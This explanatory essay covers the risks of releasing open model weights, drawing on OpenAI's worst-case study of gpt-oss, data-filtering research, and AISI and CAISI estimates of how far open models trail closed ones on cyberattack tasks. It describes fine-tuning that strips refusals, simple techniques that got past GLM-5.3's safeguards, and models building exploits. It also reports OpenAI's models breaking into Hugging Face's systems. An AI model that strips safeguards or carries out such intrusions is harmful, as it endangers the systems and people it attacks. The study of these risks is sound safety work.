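Many of the safeguards on a model like GPT-6 Astra run on its developer's computers. Such safeguards don't protect a model once its weights (the parameters it learned in training) are public, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and alter it. Some users will remove whatever safeguards remain, so the developer needs to know what the model could do after a capable adversary had modified it.

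### Why the decision is different

OpenAI can tighten Astra's filters, ban a customer or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't see what they do with their copies. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service, and it would have had no record of their activity if they had used a downloaded model instead.

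Public weights have benefits too. An organisation can run the model without sending its data to a provider, adapt it to a task, and keep using the same version even if the provider changes or retires it. Safety researchers can also study the weights directly.

Once the weights are public, anyone able to remove the refusals can make the model attempt nearly every harmful request. A low compliance rate before release is therefore almost no evidence of safety.

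### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, it tried to make the stronger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused requests.

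Researchers testing gpt-oss imagined an adversary who had expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure and at least $1 million of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on security puzzles.

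One biology test shows how misleading the released version's score can be. The test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

The researchers compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often only slightly. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

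Further training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss performed better than o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It failed mostly because it used its time poorly, had trouble using its tools or stopped too soon.

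Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching published source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

These results supported the release in two ways. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields, and the retrained model was no more capable than o3 overall. Other open models were nearly as capable, so gpt-oss would add only a little to what the public already had.

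The first argument may have held only narrowly in biology, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High only a few weeks earlier. A real adversary might also do better than the researchers, who used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Newer open models have long since overtaken gpt-oss, but developers can still use the method.

### Compared with what?

The second argument depends on what else is already public. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical level even if no single release makes a clear jump. They therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. The problem is worse for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model to lower the baseline again.

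Supporters of a release can reply that withholding one model doesn't remove the others. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, withholding the new model hinders them little and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. This is a reasonable defence of a single release, provided that the models already available are in fact nearly as good.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because the public never had a version of o3 without refusals. The researchers used that version as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. If the safeguards worked well, publishing an equally capable model would add more danger than the comparison suggests. The comparison with open models probably overstates the added danger, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models for harm and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

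The answer also depends on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time matters especially for an open model because an attacker can keep a copy and wait for better agent programs.

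### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer could try to keep a model from learning the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. But after the researchers removed its refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

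In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report better results from more thorough filtering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. A weaker filter used a second program to check the suspect documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

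The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version that tested each answer separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the ordinary multiple-choice version, but by less than circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes hazardous topics. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

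The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

But 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. At $4 an hour each, that would cost $136, and the adversary in OpenAI's study could spend thousands of times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can do this much training could cheaply do more. They think good training material may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

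Filtering doesn't work when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. The researchers argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That limits the uplift, but the model might still help a novice understand the search results.

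The researchers suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well against tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, filtering is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, which use many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Their models were also small and not very capable, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

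### How far open models trail the frontier

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leaders in cybersecurity, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that range. However, AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks.

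However, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never took full control of the target program in 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

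Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed model. The estimated lag behind closed models therefore depends on whether evaluators compare average progress or first successes.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The estimate is based on an index of cyber capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index uses different tests from AISI's, so the longer lag doesn't show that the gap has widened.

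Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, has published a more alarming account. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could do so. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

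Tests by the evaluation company Vals suggest an even smaller gap on some tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives on two simulated networks, compared with 81% for a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On the harder network, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. Two networks are a small sample, and a model can meet most of the objectives without completing an attack.

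Open models may trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced requests for help with attacks. If so, those filters also limit what other developers can copy. This is unproven, and differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

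AISI warns against applying its estimate to other fields. The gpt-oss study provides a rough comparison for biology. Its retrained model performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

### What the lag means for closed models

A closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers only until an open model has it too. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $68 billion a year to cybercrime costs. At that rate, perfect safeguards would avert about $23 billion over a four-month delay or $40 billion over seven months. The estimate is very uncertain and real safeguards are imperfect, so these figures show only that a short delay could be worth a lot.

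After the delay, an attacker can switch to the open model when the closed one refuses. Making the older closed model refuse more therefore does little to stop determined attackers, but it still hinders legitimate users. Some criminals don't wait for the best models, as the ARTEX intrusions showed.

The most capable models have also improved since these comparisons. If an open model matched GPT-6 Astra 4 to 7 months after Astra's release in September 2026, open models could become able to take over the Zero Energy network between January and April 2027. This projection is based on a few earlier models, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability.

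Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a known flaw stays dangerous until users receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of a popular browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

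Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

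Governments have little time to examine an open model before its release becomes irreversible. In August 2026 the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly didn't cover open ones. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.
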